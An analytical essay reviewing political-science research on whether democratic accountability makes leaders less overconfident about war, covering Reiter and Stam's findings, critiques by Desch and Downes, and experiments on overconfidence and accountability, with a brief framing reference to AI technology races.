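# Does democratic accountability curb overconfident wars and technology races?

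## What would it take for accountability to curb overconfidence?

Political thinkers have long asked whether democracies make better decisions about war than other states do, and since the 1990s political scientists have studied the question statistically. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies win most of the wars they start. They attributed this to elected leaders' fear of losing office after a defeat and to the better information that open societies give those leaders. Other scholars dispute both the numbers and the explanation. The more general question behind this dispute is whether people who must answer to others for their decisions are less likely to act on a false belief that they will succeed.

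The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Governments and companies are in a technology race, each afraid of coming second, and their leaders have to bet on systems whose abilities and dangers nobody can fully measure beforehand. Some of those leaders answer to voters and others to directors and investors, and it matters a good deal whether this accountability restrains them or spurs them on.

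### Confidence on the eve of war

War harms both sides, so two governments that agreed about who would win could do better by settling on roughly the terms that fighting would have produced. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a 2011 paper that uses a computer model of states at war, discusses why they fight anyway and gives one long-standing answer, that people and states tend to overrate their chances. If two governments each put their own chance of winning above one half, at least one of them is wrong, because the two chances can't add up to more than one.

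*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) cites many historians and political scientists who concluded that overconfidence on one or both sides is extremely common before wars and helps cause them. Case histories are weak evidence that overconfidence helps cause wars, because so much else is happening beforehand. Johnson and several colleagues had therefore run an experiment, published in 2006, in which people at networked computers played political leaders in a dispute and could attack one another. Only the men overestimated their probability of success. More overconfident players were more likely to attack.

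That is the kind of link the historians had in mind, but Johnson and colleagues concede that some players may have attacked because they were trying to win a game. Their follow-up study had no opponent. In May 2007 they asked 130 men at the University of California at Santa Barbara, most of them students, to respond as US president to a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. Each man chose to concede, negotiate or use force, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed. About a third of the choices were to use force. Men who chose more aggressive options were also more confident in them, but the correlation was modest (0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and it was not statistically significant for the hijacking alone. A general measure of optimism in everyday life did not predict aggression.

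The best evidence suggests that officials, like students, are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four defence colleges, and collected over 60,000 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. When officials put the chance at 90%, the statement was true 57% of the time. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident. These were quick answers, many of them about present facts such as NATO's share of world military spending, so they measure intuition and are weak evidence of what a staff would conclude after a month's work. But leaders sometimes go to war on intuition, and the study cites the Bush administration's belief that it could easily stabilise Iraq as an example.

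### Three definitions

Overconfidence here means believing that one's chance of success is higher than it is. Johnson and colleagues use nearly the same definition and illustrate it with a tennis player who expects to win three matches in four and loses them all. In the survey of officials, the word means too much certainty in either direction. For example, statements to which the officials gave only a 10% chance turned out true 32% of the time. A general who made both kinds of error would give up on some winnable battles as well as rush into some hopeless ones. The officials missed by 33 percentage points at the top of the scale and by 22 at the bottom, so they leaned towards believing things that were false.

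The initiator of a war is the state that researchers code as having started it, and the target is the state it attacks. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a Stanford review of the field, describes the usual method, in which researchers pair states year by year and record each state's regime type and what happened between them. Deciding which state started a war takes judgement. For example, Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, says only that a democracy "arguably" initiated the Vietnam War.

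Accountability is the power of others (voters, legislators, directors, investors) to remove or penalise a decision-maker for a choice or its result. This narrow definition keeps only the threat of punishment, which is the part that is supposed to frighten leaders. Scholars often add other conditions. Grant and Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) also requires that those who hold a leader to account have a recognised right to do so and judge by accepted standards. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* adds a duty for leaders to explain and justify what they did.

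Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which always comes after an act, from checks and balances, such as a veto, which can stop an act before it happens. They also class the removal of a leader by an invading army as coercion, not accountability, even if the leader started a foolish war. Because accountability comes afterwards, it can influence a decision only through what the leader expects to follow. That expectation depends partly on how the leader thinks the war will go, so a leader who is certain of victory has no reason to fear punishment for defeat.

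### The required odds

Accountability could improve decisions about war through caution, by making leaders demand better odds before they act, or through accuracy, by making their estimates of the odds truer. Reiter claims both effects for democracies. An elected leader who starts a war and loses it runs a high risk of losing office, whereas an autocrat can use repression to stay in power, so elected leaders will start only wars they seem very likely to win. Reiter argues that elected leaders also get better information, from a free press and from officers who are promoted on merit and can deliver bad news without fear.

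Reiter makes the argument in words. A small formula, which is a simplification and not his, helps to show how the two effects differ. Let *p* be the leader's believed chance of winning, and count peace as zero. Victory brings a gain *G*. Defeat costs the nation *L*, and the leader minds that loss in full. After a defeat there is also a chance *r* that the leader loses office, at a personal cost *K*. Attacking looks worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)(*L* + *rK*), which rearranges to:

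*p* > (*L* + *rK*) / (*G* + *L* + *rK*)

The right-hand side is the required odds, the chance of success that the leader demands before acting. Fear of losing office raises the required odds through *rK*. Better information affects *p*, not the required odds. The formula omits draws, and it also omits any penalty for holding back while a rival goes ahead, which would lower the required odds.

The numbers in this example are assumed for illustration. If *G* and *L* both equal 1, a leader who faces no punishment requires odds of 0.50. If *rK* is 2, the expected personal loss from defeat is twice the national loss, and the required odds rise to 0.75. Now suppose that a leader overestimates every chance of winning by 0.20 (capped at 1). This leader attacks whenever the true odds are above 0.30 if there is no punishment, or above 0.55 if there is. Suppose also that the true odds across opportunities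 for war are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate is then the midpoint between the lowest true odds the leader accepts and 1.

| Leader | Required odds | Attacks when true odds exceed | Opportunities taken | Wars won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpunished, overconfident | 0.50 | 0.30 | 70% | 65% |
| Punished, overconfident | 0.75 | 0.55 | 45% | 77.5% |
| Unpunished, accurate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
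| Punished, accurate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% | 87.5% |

The punished leader with false beliefs wins slightly more often than the unpunished leader with true ones. Someone who saw only their win records would probably conclude that the first leader was the better judge of war. So a good win record alone cannot show that a leader's beliefs are accurate, and the same is true for real democracies.

Counting how often a leader attacks also does little to distinguish caution from accuracy. Caution cuts the overconfident leader's wars from 70% of opportunities to 45%, and accuracy cuts them to 50%, but nobody observes the opportunities that leaders turned down. An early study by Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali, which Democracy Action Lab summarises, found that democracies were no less likely than other regimes to start or join disputes, though they were less likely to let them grow into wars. Caution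 or accuracy could produce that pattern, and so could several other effects.

A record of what leaders believed beforehand would distinguish them, because accurate leaders' expectations match their results on average, however often they win. On the numbers above, the unpunished overconfident leader expects on average to win 82% of the wars he starts and wins 65%. The punished one expects to win 93% and wins 77.5%. Punishment improves his results considerably but narrows the gap between expectation and result only from 17 points to about 16.

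The follow-up experiment with the 130 men had a version of this problem. The men who chose force may have been more confident only because force can bring heavy losses and a sensible person wants better odds before using it. The required-odds rule would produce that pattern without any bias. Johnson and colleagues rejected this objection, partly because Republicans were more confident than Democrats even when both had chosen the same policy in the same crisis. But none of those differences was statistically significant, and because the crises were invented, there was no true chance of success to compare the men's confidence with. The 2006 war games are better evidence on this point because the researchers could compare players' expectations with their results.

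Punishment can improve an overconfident leader's decisions by making the leader more cautious, even if the leader's estimates remain inaccurate. In the example, a war is worth starting for the nation if its true odds are above 0.50. Without punishment, the overconfident leader starts many wars below that threshold. With punishment, the leader starts none of them, but also passes up the few worthwhile wars with odds between 0.50 and 0.55. Caution is still a crude substitute for accuracy, because the same punishment makes an accurate leader pass up every war with odds between 0.50 and 0.75.

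A more serious problem is that the example assumes a constant error of 0.20, so each rise in the required odds raises the true odds equally. Real errors may not be constant. If a leader judged wars as badly as the officials in the survey judged statements, requiring an estimated 90% chance of victory would yield a true chance of 57%. If a leader's estimates had no connection with the truth, requiring higher odds would make wars rarer but would not improve the odds in those that remained.

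### When answering to others improves judgement

Fear of punishment sometimes makes people think harder, which makes them more accurate as well as more cautious. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reviews experiments in which people who had to answer for their judgements gave better-calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In other experiments, accountability made people defensive, led them to put more into projects that were already failing, or made them avoid risk across the board without becoming more accurate.

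In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect, before they make up their minds, to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

The most encouraging result comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on more than a thousand forecasters who were randomly assigned to be accountable for their accuracy, for following good method, for both, or for neither (the control group). Over ten months, they received up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The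 accountable forecasters did better than the control group. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for method, and their lead grew over time.

This result is only weak evidence that elections curb overconfidence, even though elections also judge by results. The forecasters had many questions and ten months to learn from their mistakes, and the organisers scored their forecasts directly. A head of government may start only one war in a career, and voters judge how the war went, not the leader's forecast. A leader who correctly saw an 80% chance of success and was unlucky looks much the same to them as one who was deluded.

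Professional analysts, who do forecast repeatedly, have a mixed record. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that US intelligence estimates of nuclear proliferation started out quite overconfident and improved over time. So overconfidence is not a fixed feature of government. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a survey of officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced it without any threat of punishment.

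Elected leaders fit Tetlock's conditions poorly. They usually know roughly what their voters want to hear, and by the time war is close they have often made public threats that they must defend. I therefore expect elections to increase leaders' caution more than their accuracy, but this is a guess from laboratory work, and the history of actual wars may not support it.

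## What did Reiter and Stam find about democracies that start wars?

For most of Western history, writers on war expected democracies to fight badly. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, traces this pessimism from Thucydides, who chronicled Athens's defeat by Sparta, to John F. Kennedy, who thought democracy at a disadvantage against governments built for war. The political scientist David Lake challenged this view in his 1992 article *Powerful Pacifists*. He examined the wars since 1815 that involved at least one democracy and tested whether a state's chance of winning depended on how democratic it was and on whether it had started the war. Desch calculates from Lake's model that a state scoring 10 for democracy had more than double the odds of victory of a state scoring 5, so if the state scoring 5 had an even chance of winning, the state scoring 10 would have had more than two chances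 in three.

Lake thought democracies won because they were better able to pay for war, not because their leaders chose wars carefully. He argued that elected governments interfere less in the economy for their own profit, which makes democracies richer. That wealth should help any democracy at war, whoever attacked first.

Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, used this implication to test the rival theories on all interstate wars from 1816 to 1982. If democracies win because they are richer or because their citizens support them more firmly, both initiators and targets should benefit. If they win because their leaders fear the voters and hear better arguments, only initiators should benefit, because only they choose the war. Democratic initiators were significantly more likely to win. Democratic targets were also more likely to win, but the relationship was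 weaker, so the results did not fully match either prediction.

Reiter and Stam (2002) claimed in *Democracies at War* that democracies had won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815 and had almost never lost a war they started. Desch disputes what these figures mean, but his own count is similar. He found 31 wars that involved a democracy and set aside three draws. Democracies won 23 of the other 28, or 82%. In his count of all decided wars in which one side was more democratic than the other, the more democratic side won 36 of 51, or 71%.

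### How researchers code a war

These studies take their wars from the Correlates of War data set, which also records each war's participants, initiator and winner, and how strong each state was. The project usually counts a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The recorded wins and losses therefore leave out disputes in which a government got what it wanted by threats alone or backed down in time to avoid war.

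Each observation in the statistics is one state in one war, so a war with five participants can supply five observations. Lake had 121 observations, and the main sample in *Democracies at War* has 197, from only 66 countries. Reiter and Stam split a few large wars into phases and left out seventeen wars on the project's list, including the Korean War and the Iran–Iraq War. Splitting wars added victories for both democracies and non-democracies. Israel got two in 1973, over Egypt and Syria, and Germany got separate victories over Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and France in the Second World War.

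The researchers measure democracy with the POLITY score, which subtracts a rating of a state's autocratic features from a rating of its democratic ones. The scale runs from -10 to 10, and scholars generally count a state as a democracy from 6 upwards. The score is a rough stand-in for accountability because it measures institutions, not whether a particular prime minister had a safe majority or an election in six months.

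The winner of a war is the side that came closer to achieving its military goals by the end of the fighting. Reiter defends this test because longer-term judgements keep changing. He notes that the Iraq War looked beneficial to the United States in December 2003, when American forces had just captured Saddam Hussein, but looked like a complete disaster in 2005. By this test, Iraq won its war against Kuwait in 1990, although a coalition drove it out the following year.

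Reiter is probably right that no other test would be as consistent, but this one misses an important kind of overconfidence. It counts a leader as a winner even if they were right about the invasion but disastrously wrong about the occupation. A high win rate is therefore much stronger evidence that leaders judge the fighting well than that they judge well whether a war is worth starting.

### The book's main model

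A democracy may win because it is strong or has strong allies, in which case its elections might have nothing to do with it. To allow for this, Reiter and Stam used a probit model, a standard statistical method for outcomes that take one of two values, here winning and losing. The model multiplies each characteristic of a state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

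Pr(win) = Φ(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a characteristic, such as military strength, and each *b* is its weight, or coefficient. The symbol Φ stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the total. A total of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, 1 means 84% and -1 means 16%. The method finds the coefficients that best fit the actual wins and losses. Because of the curve's shape, adding the same amount to the total raises the chance of winning a lot in an even fight but very little for a state that was already almost certain to win.

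Desch first ran the model on Reiter and Stam's data with democracy as the only characteristic. His estimates give a state at -10 on the democracy scale a 41% chance of winning and a state at 10 a 69% chance. The model fit very poorly, scoring 0.02 on a measure that approaches 1 when a model predicts nearly every result, so democracy alone explains very little of who wins wars.

The book's model 4 adds several of those other influences and raises the measure of fit to 0.52. It also estimates the effect of democracy separately for initiators and targets. One variable equals a state's POLITY score if the state started the war and zero if it did not, and a second variable does the same for targets. Desch reproduces the estimates in full:

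| Variable | Coefficient | Standard error | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, if initiator | 0.068 | 0.030 | Yes |
| Democracy, if target | 0.064 | 0.028 | Yes |
| Started the war | 0.914 | 0.342 | Yes |
| Own capabilities | 3.727 | 0.525 | Yes |
| Allies' capabilities | 4.722 | 0.684 | Yes |
| Quality ratio of forces | 0.052 | 0.033 | No |
| Terrain | -10.933 | 2.938 | Yes |
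| Strategy combined with terrain | 3.560 | 0.969 | Yes |
| Strategy (four yes-or-no variables) | 3.069 to 7.235 | 1.252 to 2.886 | Three of the four |

The variables have different units, so a larger coefficient does not necessarily mean a more important influence. The terrain coefficient is especially hard to interpret alone, because its effect depends on the strategy a state uses. But the first two rows, which matter most here, both use the POLITY scale.

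If a state with a POLITY score of 0 has an even chance of winning a war it started, then in the model it would have a 25% chance with a score of -10 and a 75% chance with a score of 10, all else equal. For a state that is the target, the corresponding figures are 26% and 74%. The effect of the score is large, and almost identical for initiators and targets.

The model assumes that each extra POLITY point adds the same amount to the total. But Desch notes that Reiter and Stam themselves suspected the relationship was curved, with the most democratic and most autocratic states winning more often than those in between. If they are right, states with a little accountability may win less often than states with hardly any.

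### Choosing wars

Reiter and Stam argue that democracies win more of the wars they start mainly because of a selection effect: their leaders start only wars they expect to win. They attribute this caution to fear of losing office. An autocrat who is unlikely to lose power after a defeat can gamble on a war with poor odds if the prize is tempting enough. In the formula for required odds, suppose victory brings a gain of 3 and defeat a national loss of 1. A leader who faces no punishment would attack at odds just over 0.25, while one who also expects a personal loss of 2 from defeat would need odds above 0.50.

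The other part of the explanation is that elected leaders get better information, both from their officers and from a "marketplace of ideas", meaning open public debate that is supposed to expose bad arguments and forecasts. We can't tell from a high win rate alone whether fear or better information explains it.

Model 4 gives surprisingly little support to either. If democracies won because they chose their wars well, democracy should help initiators much more than it helps targets, but the two coefficients differ by only 0.004. States that start wars are more likely to win them, whatever their regime. The coefficients imply an initiator advantage of 0.95 for the most democratic state and 0.88 for the most autocratic. Autocrats, too, seem either to attack when the odds favour them or to gain a good deal from striking first.

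With a sample of this size, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that democracy helps initiators considerably more than targets, or considerably less. If the two coefficients are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.04, roughly ten times the gap itself.

The controls may also hide some of the selection that the theory predicts. A cautious leader picks a weak enemy and waits until strong allies are available. Because Model 4 controls for capabilities and allies, the democracy coefficient leaves out the advantages gained this way. It reflects only factors the researchers did not measure, such as an enemy's poor morale, and any difference in how well democracies fight. Reiter cites evidence from the book that democracies become more likely to start conflicts as the balance of power moves in their favour, and the controls would hide this kind of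 choice.

For this reason, the plain record of wars started and won is better evidence than model 4 that democracies start winnable wars, but worse evidence about why they do so. A powerful state surrounded by weak ones would also have a good record, even if its leaders never considered the next election.

### Why targets win too

Reiter and Stam attribute the success of democracies that are attacked to military effectiveness, or how well a state fights once at war. They argue that societies that value the individual produce soldiers who show more initiative and officers who lead better. They tested and rejected other reasons democracies might fight well, including greater wealth, a greater ability to draw resources from the economy, and help from fellow democracies. Sutton (2018), in *Place Over Politics*, traces the pairing of careful selection of wars with battlefield effectiveness to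 a 1996 book by Stam.

The argument about soldiers creates a problem for the argument about leaders, because the same soldiers fight in the wars that a democracy starts. If their quality explains the coefficient for targets, it presumably also explains most of the nearly identical coefficient for initiators, which leaves almost nothing in model 4 for leaders' choices to explain. Reiter and Stam can reply that the controls have already absorbed the effect of those choices, but then the democracy coefficient for initiators is no longer evidence for the selection effect.

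It is hard to tell from a single war how much soldiers matter compared with other advantages. About four weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Stam argued in *Why democracies win more wars than autocracies* that the fighting so far suggested autocracies have few battlefield advantages. Russia's reported losses were 7,000 to 15,000 soldiers killed and more than 1,500 vehicles. But Ukraine was using American and British antitank weapons, which would have made any army more dangerous.

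Targets also have some choice about whether to fight. Czechoslovakia gave up its borderlands to Germany in 1938 without a war, so that dispute does not count as a democratic defeat. If elected leaders tend to give way when their position is hopeless, the democratic targets that do fight will be those with a reasonable chance of winning, and fear of defeat could explain some of their success. Reiter and Stam leave out this possibility in their 1998 test because they assume that selection can help only initiators. However, voters may punish a leader who gives in, so elected leaders may not concede more readily than autocrats.

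### Consent before the war

The explanation so far assumes that leaders fear defeat because of retrospective voting, in which voters judge them at the next election by how their decisions turned out. Reiter and Stam agree that leaders dread wasting lives in a losing cause, but they put more weight on contemporaneous consent, in which leaders seek public approval when they make a decision. On this view, voters punish leaders more for ignoring public opinion at the time than for the result.

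This change matters for overconfidence because a leader who fears defeat has a personal reason to ask whether the war can be won, while a leader who needs consent has to ask whether the public wants it. The public may be just as mistaken about the odds as the leader, so consent restrains an overconfident leader only if the public is better informed or more reluctant.

Reiter accepts that public war fever may push a reluctant leader into war. In the earlier table, the punished leader's required odds were 0.75. If that leader would also suffer a loss of 1 for refusing to fight, the required odds fall to 0.50, the same as for a leader who faces no punishment. According to the publisher's summary of *Democracies at War*, Reiter and Stam also found that democracies are willing to start wars of empire or genocide if their societies consent.

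Covert action shows how democracies act without this consent. Reiter and Stam argue that elected governments acting in secret behave more like other states, undertaking doomed ventures and using violence against other democracies. This is what we would expect if the need for public consent normally restrains leaders. But secrecy also excludes journalists and legislators who might have exposed a bad plan, so we can't tell from these failures whether leaders chose badly because they had less fear of voters or because they had less information.

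### Short wars and long ones

Public support for a war falls as casualties mount, and Reiter and Stam think elected leaders therefore try to avoid long wars as well as losing ones. They expect democracies either to win quickly or to accept a compromise. *The Declining Advantages of Democracy*, a 1998 article by Scott Bennett and Stam, studied the length and outcome of wars together and found that the democratic advantage fades as a war lengthens.

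This finding fits a theory based on consent, because a government that loses public support has to settle for less. It also fits the possibility that elected leaders are good at judging an opening campaign but poor at judging what happens when the enemy refuses to give up. But some fading would occur even if neither explanation were true, because easy wars end early. The wars still going after a year or two are mostly those in which neither side had much of an advantage at the start.

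The tendency to compromise also affects the win rate, because model 4 includes only wins and losses. It leaves out democracies that start a war, fail to win it and settle for a draw, even though they have probably misjudged their chances. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, reports that once draws are included as an outcome, the advantage is no longer statistically significant for either democratic initiators or democratic targets.

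## Does the finding survive its critics?

Besides leaving out draws, Reiter and Stam had to decide which fighting made up a single war, who had started it and who had won. Desch disputed many of these decisions in 2002 and concluded that regime type hardly matters to a state's chances in war. Downes later disputed the statistical tests. Reiter and Stam answered both, and the argument lasted most of a decade.

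### Fair and unfair tests

Desch took the 75 wars since 1815 in the Correlates of War data and asked whether each was a fair test of the claim that democracy helps states win. He set aside 54. Some of these could never have tested the claim, because the war ended in a draw, the two sides had equal POLITY scores or the scores were missing. He rejected most of the others for one of four reasons:

- The data treat several separate conflicts as one war.
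- The democracy fought in a mixed alliance and supplied less than half of its strength on at least two of three measures, such as steel production, troops and population.
- The war was a gross mismatch, in which one side had more than twice the other's strength on two of those measures.
- One side had far more at stake than the other.

The Second World War fails on the first three counts. Desch divides it into three conflicts and treats only the first, which the democracies lost, as a fair test. In the spring of 1940, Germany defeated Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands with slightly fewer troops and less steel than they had. The Allies then beat Germany, but the Soviet Union did most of the fighting, and about 85% of the German army served on the eastern front for most of the war. In the Pacific, the United States and its partners beat Japan while producing thirteen times as much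 iron and steel.

In the 21 fair tests that remained, the more democratic side won 12 times, or 57%. Many of these wars were between two undemocratic states, such as Russia and Japan in 1904. When Desch required at least one clear democracy, he was left with nine fair tests, and the democracies won six.

These totals depend on a few decisions. Desch's footnotes add up to 13 wins and 8 losses because they put a Central American war of 1885 on the opposite side from his appendix. More importantly, two of the three defeats for clear democracies, the Battle of France and the First World War up to 1917, were parts of larger wars that democracies ended up winning. Without them, clear democracies won six of seven fair tests. But Desch also counts Israel's victories in 1948 and 1967 as fair tests, although he says elsewhere that Israel did well in them because its survival was at stake. Removing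 those two instead lowers the record to four out of seven.

*International Security* published three replies to Desch in 2003, along with his response. Reiter and Stam argued that cutting so many cases skewed his results. Lake argued that Desch's research design did not provide a fair test.

The argument about selection effects, at least, is right. If elected leaders pick weak opponents, they should be starting grossly mismatched wars, and a test that excludes those wars can't detect that choice. Reiter makes a similar point in *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011), a debate with Desch and Downes. He argues that a democracy that won because it had the larger army may have had a leader who foresaw that the larger army would win. Desch would include mismatches only if someone could prove that democracy had caused the imbalance. That is a reasonable demand of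 a theory about how well democracies fight, but a theory about how they choose wars requires only that the leader noticed the imbalance.

Twenty-one wars are also too few to settle the question. If the more democratic side had an even chance in each war, it would win 12 or more of them about 33% of the time. If its true win rate were 71%, the figure in Desch's count of all decided wars, it would still win 12 or fewer about 13% of the time.

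Desch's own probit estimates, which use democracy as the only characteristic, have the same weakness. He ran the model on all of Reiter and Stam's data, then corrected the codings he thought wrong and kept only the fair tests. The last two rows below convert his coefficients into chances of winning:

| | All cases | Fair tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 197 | 34 |
| Democracy coefficient | 0.036 | 0.036 |
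| Standard error | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| Chance of winning at POLITY -10 | 41% | 24% |
| Chance of winning at POLITY 10 | 69% | 51% |

The coefficient is no longer statistically significant, but the estimated gap between the most democratic and most autocratic states barely changes, from 28 percentage points in the first column to 27 in the second. The standard error grew by a factor of 2.3, close to the factor of about 2.4 normally expected when a sample is cut from 197 observations to 34. Desch's fair tests therefore cannot confirm a democratic advantage, but they don't show that it disappears either.

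### How large is the effect?

Desch also argued that democracy matters very little even if the effect is real. He calculated the marginal effect of each variable in Reiter and Stam's model 4, meaning the rate at which the chance of winning rises as that variable rises, with the other variables at their averages. The effect was 0.027 for democracy if the state started the war, 1.475 for the state's own capabilities and 1.869 for its allies' capabilities. Desch concluded that democracy had one of the smallest effects in the model.

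But these numbers are in different units. The figure for democracy is the effect of one point on the 21-point POLITY scale. The figure for capabilities is the effect of a whole unit, which must be an enormous step, since no state's chance of winning can rise by 147 percentage points. At the same rate, moving 20 points from one end of the POLITY scale to the other would have an effect of about 0.54, the same as a rise in capabilities of 0.36 of a unit.

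A better comparison, which Desch doesn't make, would multiply each marginal effect by how much that variable usually differs between states at war. He does point out that Stam's 1996 book also found a relatively small effect for democracy, so he may still be right about the ranking. His stronger evidence is that democracy on its own explains very little of who wins. He also cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft, who found that the stronger side won nearly 71% of interstate wars between 1800 and 1998. The more democratic side won 71% of the decided wars in Desch's count, so regime type seems to predict the winner about as well as strength does. But the two counts cover different sets of wars, and stronger states are often the more democratic ones, so these figures don't separate the effect of democracy from the effect of strength.

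### Three countries

In Reiter and Stam's data, Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56% of the cases involving the most democratic states (those with POLITY scores of 9 or 10) and 75% of those states' victories. Standard statistical methods treat each case as independent evidence. If Britain wins mainly because it is a rich island with strong allies, each new British victory adds much less evidence about democracy than an independent case would.

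According to what Desch calls the preconditions argument, wealth, education, secure borders and weak neighbours make it easier for a country both to become democratic and to win wars. If so, democracy and victory would be correlated even if elections had no effect on which wars countries chose or how they fought them.

He tests this argument on two countries with long histories before democracy. Britain has won 35 of about 43 wars since 1648, or 81%, and France has won 18 of 31, or 58%. In the Correlates of War data, which begin in 1815, Britain won 8 of 9 wars and France won 9 of 16. Each country's record since 1648, a period mostly before modern democracy, looks much the same as its record since 1815.

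The British record does suggest that a country can win most of its wars without a modern electorate. But the comparison with France is less useful than it looks, because France was also an inconsistent democracy, and Reiter and Stam would expect such a country to win less often. We also cannot tell whether democracy improved Britain's record, because the two British counts come from different sources and, with only nine wars, one more defeat lowers the win rate by 11 points.

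### What counts as winning

The data contain very few democracies that started wars. Desch counts sixteen among the 197 observations in the exchange that Ball and colleagues published. He says six of these are miscoded, and that removing five cases makes the link between democracy, starting a war and winning it statistically insignificant. A critic who can choose which five to remove could probably weaken any result this way. Still, with so few cases, each war changes their win rate by about six percentage points, so a dispute about one small war in eastern Europe can matter a good deal.

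| War | Initiator | Reiter and Stam's coding | Desch's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo-Polish War, 1920 | Poland (disputed by Desch) | Polish victory | At best a draw |
| Sinai, 1956 | Israel | Israeli victory | Not a victory |
| War of Attrition, 1969–70 | Egypt | Israeli victory | Draw |
| Lebanon, 1982 | Israel | Israeli victory | Draw |

Poland invaded Ukraine in April 1920 with some 52,000 soldiers, and the data set counts this as the start of the war. Desch argues that the war began early in 1919, when Polish and Soviet troops were both moving into land the German army had just left, so nobody can say for certain who started it. Reiter replies that the earlier clashes were tiny. In one, 62 Polish soldiers captured about 80 Soviet soldiers. If he is right, the clashes fall well short of the 1,000 deaths the data set requires for a war, and April 1920 is the correct start date under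 the data set's rules.

The war's result is harder to judge. Poland gained territory in the treaty that ended the war, but Desch argues that the Soviets had offered more in January 1920. Reiter answers that the offer was for a temporary line between the armies, not a border, and that the Soviets withdrew it before any talks. Norman Davies, the historian on whom both men rely, thought it difficult to call either side the outright winner. In 2002 Desch himself counted the war as a fair test that a democracy had won, so he has since changed his mind.

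For accountability, it matters more whether anyone could have punished Józef Piłsudski, who chose this war and ran Poland's army and most of its foreign policy. Reiter stresses that Poles had elected a parliament in January 1919, that it could dismiss ministers, and that Piłsudski twice offered to resign in July 1920, when the war was going badly. Desch stresses that voters had never chosen Piłsudski, that he later passed up a presidency he was almost certain to win, and that he seized power in a coup in 1926. Piłsudski cared so little for elected office that he probably didn't choose this war with the next election in mind. Poland's POLITY score reflects its elected parliament, but doesn't show that the parliament could control him.

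In the Sinai War, Israel attacked Egypt under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which wanted to seize the Suez Canal. Israel captured Gaza and the Sinai peninsula, and the United States then forced all three countries to give up what they had taken. Reiter and Stam count the war as an Israeli victory because they judge wars by military goals at the end of the fighting. Desch disagrees because Israel had to hand the land back. Reiter replies that Israel still gained, since United Nations peacekeepers stayed in Sinai, Israeli ships could use the Gulf of Aqaba, and France went on supplying arms.

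Reiter's argument is good for Israel, but it does not extend to Britain and France, which set out to take the canal and had to leave without it. Their leaders badly misjudged how their most important ally would react, and the military test does not record that kind of mistake.

The War of Attrition matters less for the selection effect because Egypt, an autocracy, started it. Reiter and Stam call it an Israeli victory, while the Correlates of War dataset lists it as a draw. Desch quotes an Israeli commander, Ezer Weizman, who thought the Egyptians had fared better. Reiter says Weizman was complaining about Israel's failure to press on across the canal. Israel lost 260 soldiers in action, Egypt probably lost thousands, and Egypt did not drive Israel out of Sinai. Whether the war was an Israeli victory or a draw, an autocrat started it and failed to get what he wanted, which is consistent with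 Reiter and Stam's theory.

The war in Lebanon is harder to reconcile with the selection effect, since Israel started it and the compilers also call it a draw. Desch accepts only one of the three wars Israel started, the Six-Day War of 1967, as clear support for the effect.

Reiter's best answer is that anyone who judges democracies' wars by their long-term results must judge autocracies' wars the same way. He lists eleven autocratic victories that would then count as defeats, including Germany's conquests of Poland, France and Norway in the Second World War. A stricter standard would lower the win rates of both kinds of state, and the gap between them might survive or even grow. Desch is right that wars are fought for their long-term results, but we can't learn how democracies compare with other states by recoding a few Israeli and Polish wars.

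### Draws and latecomers

Downes's objection concerns the design of the test and does not depend on rereading the history of particular wars. He still tested all belligerents together, but he counted draws as a possible outcome and put states that joined a war already in progress into a separate group. Reiter and Stam had classified every belligerent as an initiator or a target. A state that joins late can see how the war is going, so its success is weak evidence of its ability to forecast.

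An invented example shows how much draws can matter. Suppose democracies start 20 wars, of which they win 15, draw four and lose one, and autocracies also start 20, of which they win 13, draw one and lose six. If we ignore the draws, democracies win 94% and autocracies 68%, a gap of about 25 points. If we count them, democracies win 75% and autocracies 65%, a gap of only 10 points. Real democracies may well draw more often than autocracies, because Reiter and Stam themselves found that democracies tend to seek a draw as a war drags on.

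With both changes, democratic initiators, targets and joiners were still somewhat more likely to win than autocratic ones, but none of the three differences was statistically significant.

Reiter and Stam replied to Downes in *Correspondence* (Reiter, Stam and Downes, 2009), and he answered them there. In the exchange published by Ball and colleagues, Downes says that they did not directly dispute his results but said he had tested the wrong version of their theory. He had compared democracies with all other states combined. They wanted three groups, with democracies winning most often, autocracies next, and regimes that mix the two winning least.

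To test this, they used fractional polynomials, which replace the POLITY score with one or more of its powers, such as its square or square root, so that the fitted line can bend. Reiter says that when the line could bend, democratic initiators had a significant advantage even with nearly all of Downes's changes to the data and method.

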